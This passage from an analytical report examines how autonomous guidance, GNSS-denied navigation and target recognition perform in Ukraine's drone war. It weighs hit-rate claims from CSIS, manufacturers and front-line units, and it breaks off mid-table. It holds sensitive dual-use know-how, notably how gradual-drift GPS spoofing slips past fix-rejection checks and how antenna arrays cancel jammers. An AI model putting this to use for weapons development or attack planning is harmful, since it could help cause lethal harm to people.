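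The camera also limits how early a pilot can lock on. Another developer told Ukrainian media in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. If that is right, and the jammer reaches 300 metres, the pilot has 200 metres, or 12 seconds, to find the target, check it and lock on. If the camera could recognise targets at 1 kilometre, the pilot would have 42 seconds. The lock-on range of NORDA's modules rose from 400 metres in early versions to 2,000 by summer 2025, but a longer range helps little if the pilot can't yet identify the target.

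### Ten percent to eighty

The best-known estimate, from Kate Bondar's study for the think tank CSIS, published in March 2025, is that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent. "Navigation" is slightly misleading, since the study's discussion of these rates is mostly about the final approach, after the pilot has confirmed the target. The figures are estimates by people CSIS interviewed, who know the subject, though some of them make the modules.

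CSIS estimates that onboard guidance raises the hit rate three to four times, which fits a starting rate of 20 percent. From a starting rate of 10 percent, the gain would be seven or eight times.

In the same study, front-line operators said that missions by small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 percent. Compared with those pilots, guidance raises the success rate by a factor of 1.4 (from 50 to 70 percent) to 2.7 (from 30 to 80 percent).

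The right baseline depends on who would otherwise fly the drone. Ukraine is short of trained pilots, and CSIS reports that soldiers can learn the autonomous modes in half an hour to a day, so for many units the right comparison is with a beginner. A brigade with excellent pilots should expect a smaller gain. Neither comparison covers drones that have no pilot.

CSIS adds that units with guided drones often need only one or two per target instead of eight or nine. This is nearly the same evidence as the hit rates, since a unit needs on average a little over eight drones per hit at a 12 percent hit rate and 1.3 at 75 percent.

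The 80 percent figure also predates the study. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most FPV units were hitting their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time and new pilots as little as 10 percent, and predicted that AI-operated drones could reach around 80 percent. The official may have seen good early data, but people can easily repeat a forecast in interviews as if it were an estimate. The official also gave 30 to 50 percent as the rate for most units, whereas CSIS gives it only for highly skilled pilots. If the official was right, only beginners would see a seven-fold gain.

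### What one team's log implies

Jajcay counted flights instead of asking people about them, which makes his 43 percent more reliable than the interview figures, though it covers only one team without terminal guidance. He also used a stricter definition of a hit. The drone had to reach the intended target, identify it correctly, strike it and explode, whereas CSIS's interviewees counted a strike within a "reasonable radius". In about another 10 percent of Jajcay's sorties, the drone struck the target but the warhead failed. If duds count as hits, his team scored about 53 percent, so comparing 43 percent with 70 to 80 percent slightly overstates the software's advantage.

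His lower figure, 20 to 30 percent, includes the requests that the team turned down. From the two figures one can work out how many those were. If the team hit 43 percent of the sorties it flew, and the hits came to a share *s* of all requests, then

share of requests flown = *s* / 0.43.

The team flew 70 percent of requests if *s* is 30 percent, or 47 percent if *s* is 20 percent, and declined the rest. Commanders therefore requested between 143 and 215 sorties for every 100 in the log. Jajcay doesn't break the declined requests down by cause.

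The drones that failed before take-off can't be among the 43 percent's failures, because the other causes he lists already account for nearly all of them. That gives yet another way to count. The same team, with the same drones in the same six months, had all of these success rates:

| What one divides by | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sorties flown, counting duds as hits | about 53% |
| Sorties flown | 43% |
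| Drones prepared for launch, a quarter of which never took off | about 32% |
| Requests from commanders | 20–30% |

A manufacturer can also calculate the hit rate only from drones that locked on, which excludes those that crashed on the way. Suppose a unit flies 60 percent of the strikes that infantry request, 70 percent of its drones get close enough to lock on, 90 percent of those hit the target, and 80 percent of their warheads work. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise a 90 percent hit rate, although only about 30 percent of the infantry's requests result in a successful strike.

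Jajcay's log also provides a rough upper limit on how much guidance could have helped his team. Interference of all kinds ended 37 percent of the team's flights. Another 43 percent succeeded, which is 68 percent of the flights that interference didn't end. If guidance had made the drones immune to all interference, and the jammed flights had otherwise gone as well as the others, the team's success rate would have been 68 percent instead of 43, or 1.6 times as high. Real guidance would save fewer jammed flights than this, because some drones went down before the pilot had seen a target. It might also rescue a few flights that failed through bad aim, but it wouldn't help with duds.

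A factor of 1.6 is near the lower end of the range of 1.4 to 2.7 that CSIS's figures imply for skilled pilots. The two estimates come from very different methods, and their rough agreement is more persuasive than the 80 percent figure.

Hits per sortie can understate the benefit of onboard guidance because the measure leaves out declined missions. Suppose a team receives 100 requests, declines 40, flies 60 and hits 26 targets. If guidance lets it accept 20 of the missions it used to refuse because of jamming, and it hits half of the 80 it now flies, its hit rate rises only from 43 to 50 percent, but the number of targets hit rises from 26 to 40. The measure can also overstate the benefit. A unit with only a few guidance modules will probably save them for clear days and obvious targets, which will raise its hit rate whether or not the software works well.

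### Sellers' figures and users' figures

Companies tend to report the highest hit rates. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that in preliminary results, one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 percent with the company's products. Elsewhere the company has claimed a two- to four-fold improvement, but Defence Matters noted that nobody had published independent test data. A sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee advertised direct hits more than 70 percent of the time, according to DroneXL (2026). The president of Shield AI, an American company, put the rate at 75 percent or higher for munitions that use its software in real conflicts (Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*). Bondar, whose own study contains the most quoted figures, has warned about this market, telling the Kyiv Independent that "war's also a business"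 and that AI is something that "sounds really cool and sexy."

Soldiers' reports are more mixed. Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost* cites figures from Le Monde for The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module. When a front-line unit tried it out, all of the first ten launches hit. When a different unit, the 412th Nemesis brigade, used it in combat, roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded, according to a pilot. These samples are tiny. A module with a true hit rate of 75 percent would score ten out of ten about once in every 18 attempts, and ten out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 27 to 73 percent. Still, one would expect a drop between trial and combat, and a success rate of half is believable for a new system in its first weeks.

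A National Guard drone commander who goes by Michael was less impressed. His unit had tested guidance "a couple of times" with inconclusive results, because the target had to stand out clearly from its background. He also said that a skilled pilot with a well-configured drone could match the 80 percent hit rate developers claimed, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025). That is far above the 30 to 50 percent reported to CSIS for skilled pilots, and Michael may have been thinking of conditions without heavy jamming. Technicians who work with these weapons told The New York Times that AI-enhanced drones tend to be brittle and less accurate than drones under skilled human control.

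These complaints are more compatible with the case for guidance than they seem, because software that a pilot with a perfect picture may well out-fly can still be much better than a pilot looking at static. The pilot in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025) was describing the second situation. He had attacked what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometres away, and said that without guidance "we simply could not hit it". An average over all missions combines both situations, so whether guidance appears to help depends on how much jamming there was that month.

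Stepanenko's June 2025 review, the most sceptical of the longer studies, found that neither side had used AI drones at scale. One Ukrainian manufacturer had been testing machine vision for almost two years and still called it "raw". In its experience, guidance normally worked on fixed-wing drones flying longer distances, but quadcopters struggled to get within range of a target and to follow one that moved. Even Russia's Lancet, a much more expensive drone, had been filmed locking on to an armoured vehicle and then swerving into a pile of debris.

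Some of this is out of date. Around the time of the review, NORDA demonstrated its software to The New York Times in a field in western Ukraine, where a drone chased a car for half an hour and the driver couldn't lose it. The test was easy, in daylight with a single car and nothing in the way, but it shows that following a moving vehicle was no longer the basic obstacle it had been, at least when the drone could see the vehicle clearly.

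### The trouble with the HX-2

The HX-2, a strike drone from the Munich company Helsing, became the best-known disappointment among AI drones, but its problems are little evidence of whether guidance works. A November 2025 presentation from Germany's defence ministry, later seen by Bloomberg, reported that only 25 percent of the drones launched in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment. The Kyiv Post reported that, according to the presentation, Helsing's drones for Ukraine lacked the components for terminal guidance, mid-course guidance and target-finding software, all of which they were supposed to have. Three of Bloomberg's sources added that jamming near the front cut the drones' links to their pilots, and Ukraine paused further orders (European Pravda's *Media* (2026)).

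Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and rejected many of the findings, including the launch failures. It called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging" but did not give the figure. A ministry spokeswoman said the ministry's leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the document.

If the presentation was accurate, the HX-2 was flying without the software that was its selling point, and it failed when it lost its link, as any remotely controlled drone would. That is a bad result for Helsing, but it is hardly evidence against terminal guidance, which the drones didn't have. Hit rates that count only launched drones also leave out launch failures. If one drone in four takes off and three quarters of those hit, the buyer gets about 19 hits from 100 drones.

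The HX-2 has since gone into combat. *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), by the German broadcaster DW, describes a reporter's visit to an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk. The motor would not start on the catapult. On a later attempt the drone took off, but clouds had come in, the pilot had trouble navigating and the crew gave up. On its next deployment, in better weather and without the reporter, the crew hit a truck and had video of the strike. By then the HX-2 could propose targets and, once the pilot had confirmed one, fly on by itself. Its commander still described it as vulnerable to electronic warfare, like most drones.

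A sergeant in the unit said Helsing's older model, the HF-1, had also begun badly and now hit more than 50 percent of its targets around Pokrovsk. It isn't clear how much of that is due to software, since the German presentation had listed the HF-1 as lacking the AI components too. Helsing told DW that the HX-2 had not flown often enough at the front to be properly assessed, and did not answer a question about its hit rate.

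Two German attack drones, including the HX-2, passed live-fire trials in November 2026, and the procurement office expected first deliveries before the end of the year, according to Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026). Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reported that Germany's firm orders still covered only the qualification phase. Passing a live-warhead trial on a German range is real progress for the HX-2, which reportedly struggled to take off a year earlier, but it does not show that the drone can hit trucks under Russian jamming.

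### Keeping the pilot on a cable

Swope's case for autonomy assumes that jamming will sometimes succeed, but jamming can't stop a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable. A lesser advantage of cable is that teams don't have to wait for a free frequency. The battery also lasts longer without a radio transmitter, which uses a lot of power, so a drone can land beside a road and wait several hours for a vehicle. Besides having a heavy spool and a cable that can snag, the drone can't circle a target or double back without risking a tangle. Jajcay never flew a cable-controlled drone but knew several pilots who resisted using them.

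According to Stepanenko's review, the Russian and Ukrainian armies both had difficulties with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic cable instead. Russian developers had probably started work on cable drones to avoid waiting for the software to mature. Wire-guided weapons are decades old, and the cable drones were simple enough to build in large numbers, so Ukraine had to race to catch up.

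Guidance software now adds less to the price of a drone than cable does. In 2025 Jajcay estimated the cost of a radio drone sortie at about $500, and a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost roughly twice as much as a radio model. The cable drone has to hit twice as often to cost the same per hit, so a team that hits 43 percent of the time by radio would need to hit 86 percent of the time by cable. A guidance module adds 10 to 20 percent to the price, so the same team would need to hit only 47 to 52 percent of the time. The module is therefore probably worth buying even on the sceptics' numbers. When jamming is so heavy that radio drones hit almost nothing, the cable drone is worth its higher price.

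Putting a radio relay on a second drone can also keep the pilot involved, but this helps less near a jammer. If the relay hovered 1 kilometre from the first drone, an equally powerful jammer 200 metres from that drone would reach it with noise 25 times stronger than the relay's commands. Guiding the drone over the last stretch would therefore still require a cable or software.

Within about 25 kilometres, an army can choose between cable drones and drones with onboard guidance. The cable lets the pilot turn away in the final seconds if a civilian appears, an advantage that hit rates don't measure. Well beyond the reach of the longest cables, cable drones are no longer an alternative to onboard guidance. A side-by-side count of hits by the two types against the same kinds of targets in the same sector would settle much of this argument, but no unit seems to have published one.

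### More strikes in 2026, but few rates

Guided drones spread quickly in 2026. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) argues that terminal guidance has largely solved the jamming problem Jajcay complained about, first on short-range quadcopters and then on fixed-wing drones used to hunt supply trucks far behind the front. In July, Ukraine's state catalogue of approved equipment included the Kolibri drone with The Fourth Law's module built in, according to DroneXL (2026).

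The strongest evidence for Axe's view is the campaign against Russian supply lines. RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, reports 130 analyst-assessed strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 by drones with a range of 30 to 200 kilometres. The number had been rising since January. A radio link is hard to keep at such distances even without jamming, so it seems unlikely that pilots guided these strikes by hand. But the hit rate is unknown without the number of launches. Ukraine would get 130 hits from about 175 launches at a hit rate of 75 percent, or from 1,300 launches at 10 percent.

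RSIS also calls these drones immune to jamming because they need no link to an operator. That is fair for the control link during the attack, but a drone can still get lost on the way if jamming or spoofing corrupts its position data.

A drone that defeats jamming still has to get past other defences. Ukraine's general staff counted 7,947 Russian strike drones of the Lancet and Molniya types in the week to 4 November 2026 and said its forces had stopped 7,225 of them, almost 91 percent (hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026)). Ukraine was reporting its own success, so that share may be too high. If it is accurate, 722 drones, or 9 percent, were not stopped, and even perfect guidance could not have raised the Russian hit rate above that. As guidance makes jammers less useful, armies will put more effort into shooting drones down, so a hit rate from 2025 may be too high for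 drones facing better interceptors.

### Who had chosen the target

Nearly all of these figures, including CSIS's, describe what happens after a person has chosen the target. The crew at Borysivka checked the building before locking on, the HX-2 waits for its pilot's confirmation, and DroneXL reports that a human picks every target for the Kolibri. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, Stepanenko said that the operators of Russian drones also still have to determine what the target is, and the drone pursues it.

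A rise from 43 to 68 percent, or even from 20 to 80, is evidence that software can finish an attack a person began. It supports Swope's claim that a drone needs some way to continue without its link. Tomasi could also accept it as a case of automation taking over a task that needs speed. It doesn't show how well a drone could search a road and decide which vehicle was military by itself, because the pilot did that in all of these counts.

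A few weapons seem to go further. Stepanenko describes a Russian drone that flew in groups of two to six in spring 2025, with 30 to 50 launches a day. It reportedly found, classified and selected targets itself and needed no human authorisation to strike. George Barros, also of the Institute for the Study of War, said that partial AI guidance lets the American-designed Hornet, one of the drones now attacking Russian trucks, "independently select its target" once it is over Russian-held territory (Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*). RSIS makes a weaker claim about the same class of drone, that it homes in on targets semi-autonomously.

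If Barros is right, the supply-line campaign could become the first large body of evidence on drones that select their own targets. The public count can't provide that evidence yet, because it lists strikes on Russian logistics vehicles and would omit any case in which a drone selected a civilian van instead.

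## Finding position when satellite navigation fails

Terminal guidance helps a drone that has lost contact with its pilot within sight of a target, but one that loses satellite navigation 200 kilometres earlier needs another way to work out its position. It can add up its own movements, track the ground with a camera, or compare its sensor readings with a stored map.

### Adding up movements

Dead reckoning means working out the current position from a known starting point, using speed, direction and time. Sailors did this with a compass and a knotted rope. A drone has an inertial unit that measures acceleration, and its computer adds up the accelerations to get the speed, then adds up the speeds to get the distance. This needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam or spoof it, and it works at night, in cloud and over water.

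The errors add up too. Suppose an accelerometer reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, about a thousandth of gravity. After *t* seconds the position is wrong by ½ × 0.01 × *t*² metres, which is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. Better sensors have smaller errors, but they are expensive for a drone that flies only once.

A small error in direction also matters. If a vehicle travels 10 kilometres with its heading off by 1°, it ends up to one side of its intended position by

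10,000 m × sin 1° ≈ 175 m.

A drone looking for an oil refinery would still find it, but one sent to hit a particular house would not.

Even good inertial systems drift. *Belief-Driven Quantum Magnetometer Control for GPS-Denied Navigation* (2026) uses recordings from a survey aircraft near Ottawa with a navigation-grade inertial system, roughly what an airliner carries. That system's position was off by 92 to 2,203 metres at the start of the test stretches. Dead reckoning alone therefore can't explain very precise hits after a long flight. In *Jamming doesn’t stop Russia hitting bridges* (Vivdych, 2026), a Ukrainian expert argues this about Russia's Iskander ballistic missiles and suggests that they correct their aim with a radar scan just before impact.

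### Following the ground with a camera

Visual odometry infers movement from successive images. Software picks out distinctive points in one image, such as the corner of a roof, finds them again in the next, and calculates how the camera must have moved. A single camera can't distinguish a small movement close to the ground from a large one higher up, so the software also needs the drone's height or readings from an inertial unit. The estimated position still drifts, because each one is calculated from the previous one, but usually much more slowly than with a cheap inertial unit alone.

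The camera also needs distinctive points on the ground to track. Cloud and darkness hide them, although a thermal camera helps at night. Snow and bare fields have few such points, and those on waves move. Tracking is also harder from higher up because the same drone movement shifts the image only a tenth as far at 300 metres as at 30. Skydio, an American drone maker, told CSIS that its system at first worked only below 30 metres because there were too few visual features at greater heights. The company says better software and more data have raised the limit to 300 metres, but the CSIS study gives no position errors for this claim.

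The Ukrainian company ZIR reported a three-mile flight without GPS that ended where it began. Returning to the start is an easier test than reaching a target, because a constant heading error rotates the whole route around the starting point and so disappears when the drone returns. On a three-mile out-and-back flight, a drone with a 1° heading error would finish in the right place but be about 40 metres off at the far end, where a strike drone needs to be accurate.

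### Matching the view to a map

Map matching software compares sensor readings with a stored map and looks for the place that fits best. As *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) explains, this gives a position in global coordinates, which can correct the drift that has built up since the start.

CSIS found the method on Ukraine's long-range drones, and Russia may be adopting it too. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, reported a Ukrainian defence adviser's statement that Russia's Geran attack drones could now navigate by Google map imagery. Two weeks earlier, Zoria (2026), in *Russia is launching a faster Geran-5 at Ukraine*, reported a similar claim from a channel that monitors Russian attacks, but Ukrainian officials had not confirmed it.

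Matching a camera's view to a stored image can fail when the two look different. *SASGeo* (2026) lists altitude, season, light, viewpoint and the age of the map among the possible causes. In a war, a village on last year's satellite image may now be rubble. Open fields are also hard to tell apart, and the open sea has no features for a camera to match.

Matching also gets harder as the search area grows, because more places resemble the right one. Some methods, including *SatFix* (2026), avoid this by assuming that the drone is in a known region. But the longer a drone has been drifting, the larger that region has to be.

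Terlizzi and Fathian (2026), in *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments*, tested how large an area software can search to locate a drone. Their software detects buildings in the camera images and compares their shapes and arrangement with a public database of building outlines. It ignores colours and textures, which change with the seasons. On recordings from seven real drone flights at about 100 metres, it found the right place every time in an area of 254 square kilometres, with final errors of 4 to 38 metres. In an area of 452 square kilometres, it succeeded on five of the seven. The methods they compared it with failed on all seven flights at both sizes. These results are impressive for towns, but farmland has few buildings to match, and bombing changes the outlines the method depends on.

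Map matching can use other sensors when a camera won't work. Radar works through cloud and darkness, which is why the boat in the Solent used it. Rocks in the Earth's crust also cause small local variations in the magnetic field, and a sensitive enough instrument can measure these for comparison with a magnetic map. Q-CTRL, a quantum technology company, tested its own magnetic navigation system in aircraft and on the ground. In *Quantum-assured magnetic navigation achieves positioning accuracy better than a strategic-grade INS* (2025), the company reported that its system was more accurate than a top-grade inertial system.

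### A contest on a Bavarian airbase

A federal innovation agency ran a more independent test at Erding airbase in Germany, challenging nine European teams to fly a drone along a 9-kilometre course without satellite navigation. The drones had to stay below 25 metres and find waypoints marked by red flags. Each team received the course on a paper map half an hour before the start. In *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients*, Werner, Čapek and colleagues (2025) describe the winning drone, which they built at the Czech Technical University in Prague.

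The drone used visual odometry and a compass, and measured the height of its surroundings with a laser scanner. Its software kept many guesses about its position at once. It moved each guess according to the odometry, then favoured those where trees and buildings on the map matched the scan. Parts of the airbase looked alike, so the guesses sometimes gathered in several places, and the software then chose the largest group.

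| Terrain | Flight length | Average error, odometry and compass | Average error with map matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 1,256 m | 53 m | 7 m |
| Urban | 939 m | 31 m | 10 m |
| Urban | 1,023 m | 27 m | 6 m |
| Urban and open field | 872 m | 14 m | 11 m |
| Urban and open field | 939 m | 9 m | 11 m |
| Forest | 1,371 m | 8 m | 9 m |

Matching helped most when the drift was large. When the odometry was already good, matching made no clear difference, because the team's reconstruction of the true path from video and laser data could itself be off by up to 5 metres. In an earlier test flight, the team gave the software a starting position that was off by 32 metres, and the software reduced the error to about 4 metres once it had trees to match.

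The competition also showed how hard the problem still was. Only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 metres autonomously, and two of those three drifted badly and reached no more than two waypoints each. Some teams tried matching satellite images, which worked poorly so close to the ground. The winner's longest flight in the table covered less than a sixth of the course, which the team blames on batteries and hardware, not navigation. Its compass was sometimes wrong by up to 30°, and the team found compasses unreliable near reinforced concrete. An uncorrected 30° error would put a drone 500 metres to one side for every kilometre it flew. There was smoke and strong wind, but nobody was trying to deceive the drones.

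### Combining estimates

No method works everywhere, so most serious systems use several. Sensor fusion combines their estimates and gives more weight to those with smaller expected errors. The standard weight is one divided by the square of the error. Suppose that dead reckoning has a typical error of 100 metres and map matching has one of 20. Map matching then gets 25 times as much weight, and if the errors are independent, the combined estimate has a typical error of

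1 / √(1/100² + 1/20²) ≈ 19.6 m.

The combined estimate is barely better than map matching alone. Combining map matching with dead reckoning is useful mainly because conditions change. If the drone flies over a lake, where map matching is useless, the software can give more weight to dead reckoning until the far shore comes into view. This works only if the software's estimate of each error is realistic. The errors also have to be independent, and two cameras that use the same outdated map may make the same error.

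Shield AI told CSIS that its Hivemind software combines cameras, inertial units and GPS in this way. In a demonstration in Ukraine in late 2024, its V-BAT drone flew on a test range against seven powerful jammers. It then took off 40 kilometres behind the front, flew another 95 kilometres into contested territory, found a Russian air-defence battery and relayed the coordinates for a successful rocket strike. This is good evidence that the drone could navigate well enough for the mission, but it comes from the company and includes no measured position error. The drone also had a communications link for at least part of the flight, because it sent the coordinates back.

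### Rejecting a false satellite fix

Fusion can also help detect spoofing. Before accepting a satellite fix, the software uses the other sensors to predict where the drone should be. It rejects the fix if it is much farther from the predicted position than ordinary errors would explain. With a prediction error of 100 metres and a satellite error of 5 metres, the two positions should typically differ by about 100 metres. A rule that rejects differences of more than three times that, or 300 metres, would block a sudden jump of 600 metres.

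Slow drift is harder to notice. Suppose a false signal starts at the true position and moves away by 2 metres every second. Each new fix is only 2 metres from the expected one, so the software accepts it, corrects its position and makes the next prediction from there. After five minutes the position is 600 metres off. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) classes gradual drift as a stealthy attack, and cites one that misled self-driving car software in more than 90 percent of attempts.

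A better check adds up small mismatches over time, but it is slow. Clements, Yoder and Humphreys (2022), in *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles*, cite one such method that needed 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 metres per second, by which time the position was 75 metres off. Another took three minutes. Their own method compares satellite and inertial measurements to within a centimetre. When a car hits a bump, its antenna moves in ways a spoofer can't predict, so a false signal won't show the same movement. The method detected simulated attacks within two seconds, using sensor data from drives around Austin, Texas.

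Stricter checks raise more false alarms. Mismatches also grow when satellite signals are weak or bounce off buildings, according to *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026), so a strict check may reject genuine fixes in a city. *Towards Resilient UAV* (2019) explains that passing the check doesn't prove a fix is genuine, only that there isn't enough evidence of an attack. The check is weakest after long jamming. If the prediction error has grown to a kilometre, a fix that is 2 kilometres off still looks plausible.

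### Russia's guided bombs

An army can also protect the satellite signal instead of replacing it. Russia fits ordinary bombs with wings and a guidance kit that uses satellite navigation. According to UNITED24 Media, a bomb that loses the signal continues on inertial data and becomes less accurate with time and distance.

In December 2026 the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua published an analysis of Russian guided-bomb craters in satellite images, *У 2026 році російські КАБи суттєво збільшили точність ударів (аналіз супутникових знімків)* (Drozdova, 2026). A soldier told Drozdova that the bombs had mostly fallen in fields in 2024 and 2025 but were now much more accurate. Russia often bombs whole tree lines in the hope of hitting positions hidden there, so craters outside the fields are a rough sign of accuracy. In an area near Selydove in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters were outside the fields.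 Random bombing would have put about 218 there, so the ratio of actual to expected craters was 1.3, according to Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026). In an area near Huliaipole from May to July 2026, the ratio ranged from almost 2 to 3.5.

The researchers warn that the measure is inexact because they don't know where the Russians were aiming. The measure also depends on the landscape. Suppose that 14 percent of bombs land outside the fields as intended and the rest fall at random. If 31 percent of the ground is not field, as near Selydove, the ratio is 1.3. If only 10 percent is not field, the ratio is about 2.3, even though accuracy is unchanged. But a narrow tree line is also harder to hit, which lowers the ratio. The soldier's account makes a real improvement likely, but its size is uncertain.

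The researchers credit better antennas. An antenna with several elements can combine their signals so that noise from one direction cancels out. In principle, *n* elements can cancel up to *n* − 1 jammers in different directions. The antennas on Russia's bombs had four elements until early 2024, when versions with eight appeared. Versions with twelve followed in 2025, and Militarnyi's *More Resistant to Electronic Warfare* reported one with sixteen that November. Going from eight elements to sixteen would raise the limit from seven jammers to fifteen. This fits the estimate in *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) that Ukraine needs about twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded Shahed drone.

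These bombs could get past more jamming without a new way to navigate. The advantage may not last, as Swope would predict. The ratio near Huliaipole fell slightly between May and July, and the researchers suspect that Ukrainian electronic warfare was adapting. The bombs are also imprecise. Aris (2026), in *Russia's glide bombs are wildly inaccurate*, counted 8,385 of them in July and argues that Russia relies on quantity. Both accounts can be right, because a bomb can be much more accurate than last year's and still usually miss.

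### What people still do

A drone that finds its own way still follows a route that people planned. One operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, told CSIS that each mission comes with a 15 to 20 page plan that describes the flight minute by minute and includes satellite images and details of air defences. The target may be more than 1,250 kilometres away, and planners have to allow for wind and for pipes that could block the final approach. They can also help the navigation software by choosing a route over distinctive ground and checking that the map is recent.

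People can also notice when a plausible position doesn't match what they see. *SatFix* observes that a skilled operator can work out where a drone is from a map and the camera view. An operator might also use clues that aren't on the map, such as streetlights in a region that should be blacked out. A programmed ban on crossing a border can't replace this judgement, because it relies on the position the drone calculates. If spoofing did divert the drones that hit Latvia, their computers may have placed them inside Russia all along.

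But the operator needs a video feed, and CSIS reports that Lyutyi drones often fly without one. On those flights, people contribute to navigation mostly before launch.

Even people who want to keep human judgement central have little reason to object to software that estimates a drone's position. Tomasi would give software the tasks that need speed or repetition, and this one has to be done many times a second. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, it is prediction rather than judgement. The drone's position doesn't depend on what a commander values, and engineers can measure the error in tests.

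The separation is less clear for a weapon that attacks stored coordinates. If its position estimate is 600 metres off, it will miss by about that distance and strike whatever is there, even if a person chose the target correctly. A person who steers the final approach, as on the Lyutyi, can catch such an error.

Jamming can also lead a drone to select its own targets as well as navigate by itself. On 2 December 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that electronic warfare over Kyiv had limited what Russian drones could do and forced them to select targets with their onboard systems, according to NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). If he is right, the jamming protected the intended targets, but software then selected what the drones would hit instead.

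## Recognising targets from poor or deceptive data

A drone that selects its own targets must first recognise them. Target recognition software detects, classifies and tracks objects in sensor data. Pilots use it too, because it can search video for hours without tiring. A pilot with a working link can look at the object the software has marked and reject it, but nobody can correct a mistake when there is no link.

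### Detection, classification and tracking

CSIS divides target recognition into three steps. The software detects an object of interest, classifies it as a vehicle, person or building, for example, and then tracks it by updating its position and predicting its movement. A failure at any step can make the attack fail. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, all three succeed 73 percent of the time. If bad weather lowers the success rate of each step to 70 percent, the combined rate falls to 34 percent.

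Detection depends on contrast. In fog a grey truck fades into a grey field, and snow can cover a vehicle's outline. A thermal camera can find a warm engine at night, but fog, rain and snow make both thermal and ordinary cameras less effective. Radar and microphones are alternatives, but they also have limits.

Targets are harder to classify from further away because the image shows less detail. If a camera's picture is 1,280 pixels wide and covers an angle of 30°, it spans about 540 metres at a distance of 1 kilometre, so a 6-metre truck is 14 pixels long. The same truck is 48 pixels long at 300 metres and only 7 at 2 kilometres. Fourteen pixels may be enough to tell a truck from a shed, but probably not to tell an army truck from a farmer's. According to CSIS's interviewees, the average range in combat has already increased from 300 metres to 1 kilometre, and software can reach 2 kilometres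 in the best conditions. Many FPV drones still use analogue video, which is cheap and reliable but has poor resolution.

Partial cover makes both classification and tracking harder. A truck under trees may show only a bonnet and one wheel. If two vehicles drive behind a building and one comes out, the software may carry on tracking the wrong one.

New types of vehicle mostly affect classification. Many classifiers can only choose among the categories they have learned, so they put an unfamiliar vehicle in whichever category fits best. Welding a metal cage over a tank can make it unfamiliar to a classifier that has learned to recognise that model. Classifiers that use sound have the same problem. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their noise, needs about a week of recordings before it can recognise a new type.

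### When the battlefield differs from the training data

Engineers use the term distribution shift when a model receives data unlike the data it was trained on. A recognition model learns from labelled pictures which patterns go with which label, and these may not be the patterns a person would use. If most of its tank pictures show summer fields, it may learn green surroundings as part of the pattern for a tank, and then miss a tank in snow even though the tank's shape is the same.

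The US military had this problem early with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video and other images. The area where the team first deployed the software had more scrub and fewer buildings than the training videos, and animals that did not appear in them. General Shanahan, who led the project, said in Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) that the software still worked, but that the first five days of a deployment were important for refining it. Analysts corrected the objects it mislabelled. This is a sensible remedy for surveillance, but it is much harder to apply to a drone that has lost contact and blows up at the end of its flight, because the crew may never find out what it got wrong.

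Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* recounts a 2021 talk by Major General Daniel Simpson about an experimental US Air Force target recognition program. The program first used data from a sensor that searched at a slant for one surface-to-surface missile. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost straight above. The program was right about 25 percent of the time, while reporting 90 percent confidence. Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change caused the errors, and Simpson's account gives no sample size. But a drone in combat can easily face several changes at once too.

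Jamming a drone's radio link can make recognition harder, even though it doesn't blur the picture that reaches the onboard computer, because the camera of a drone that has drifted off course may point at a different village or record the target from an angle that nobody planned for.

More varied training data would help, but armies can't collect pictures of enemy missiles as easily as a car company collects pictures of pedestrians. Some developers generate artificial images from real ones to fill in missing angles and conditions. Ukrainian companies tend to use small models that run on cheap chips and are quick to update. They train these models on small datasets, then retrain them with recent footage. Frequent retraining shortens the period in which a new vehicle or disguise can confuse the software, though it can't help a drone that is already in the air.

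### Why most alerts can be false

Even good software can produce mostly false alerts when real targets are rare. For example, an area might contain 1,000 vehicle-like objects, of which 20 are military. In clear conditions, the software might detect 90 percent of the military vehicles and raise false alarms for 5 percent of the other objects. In poor conditions, it might detect 60 percent and raise false alarms for 15 percent.

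| | Clear data | Degraded data |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles flagged | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Other objects flagged | 49 of 980 | 147 of 980 |
| Total alerts | 67 | 159 |
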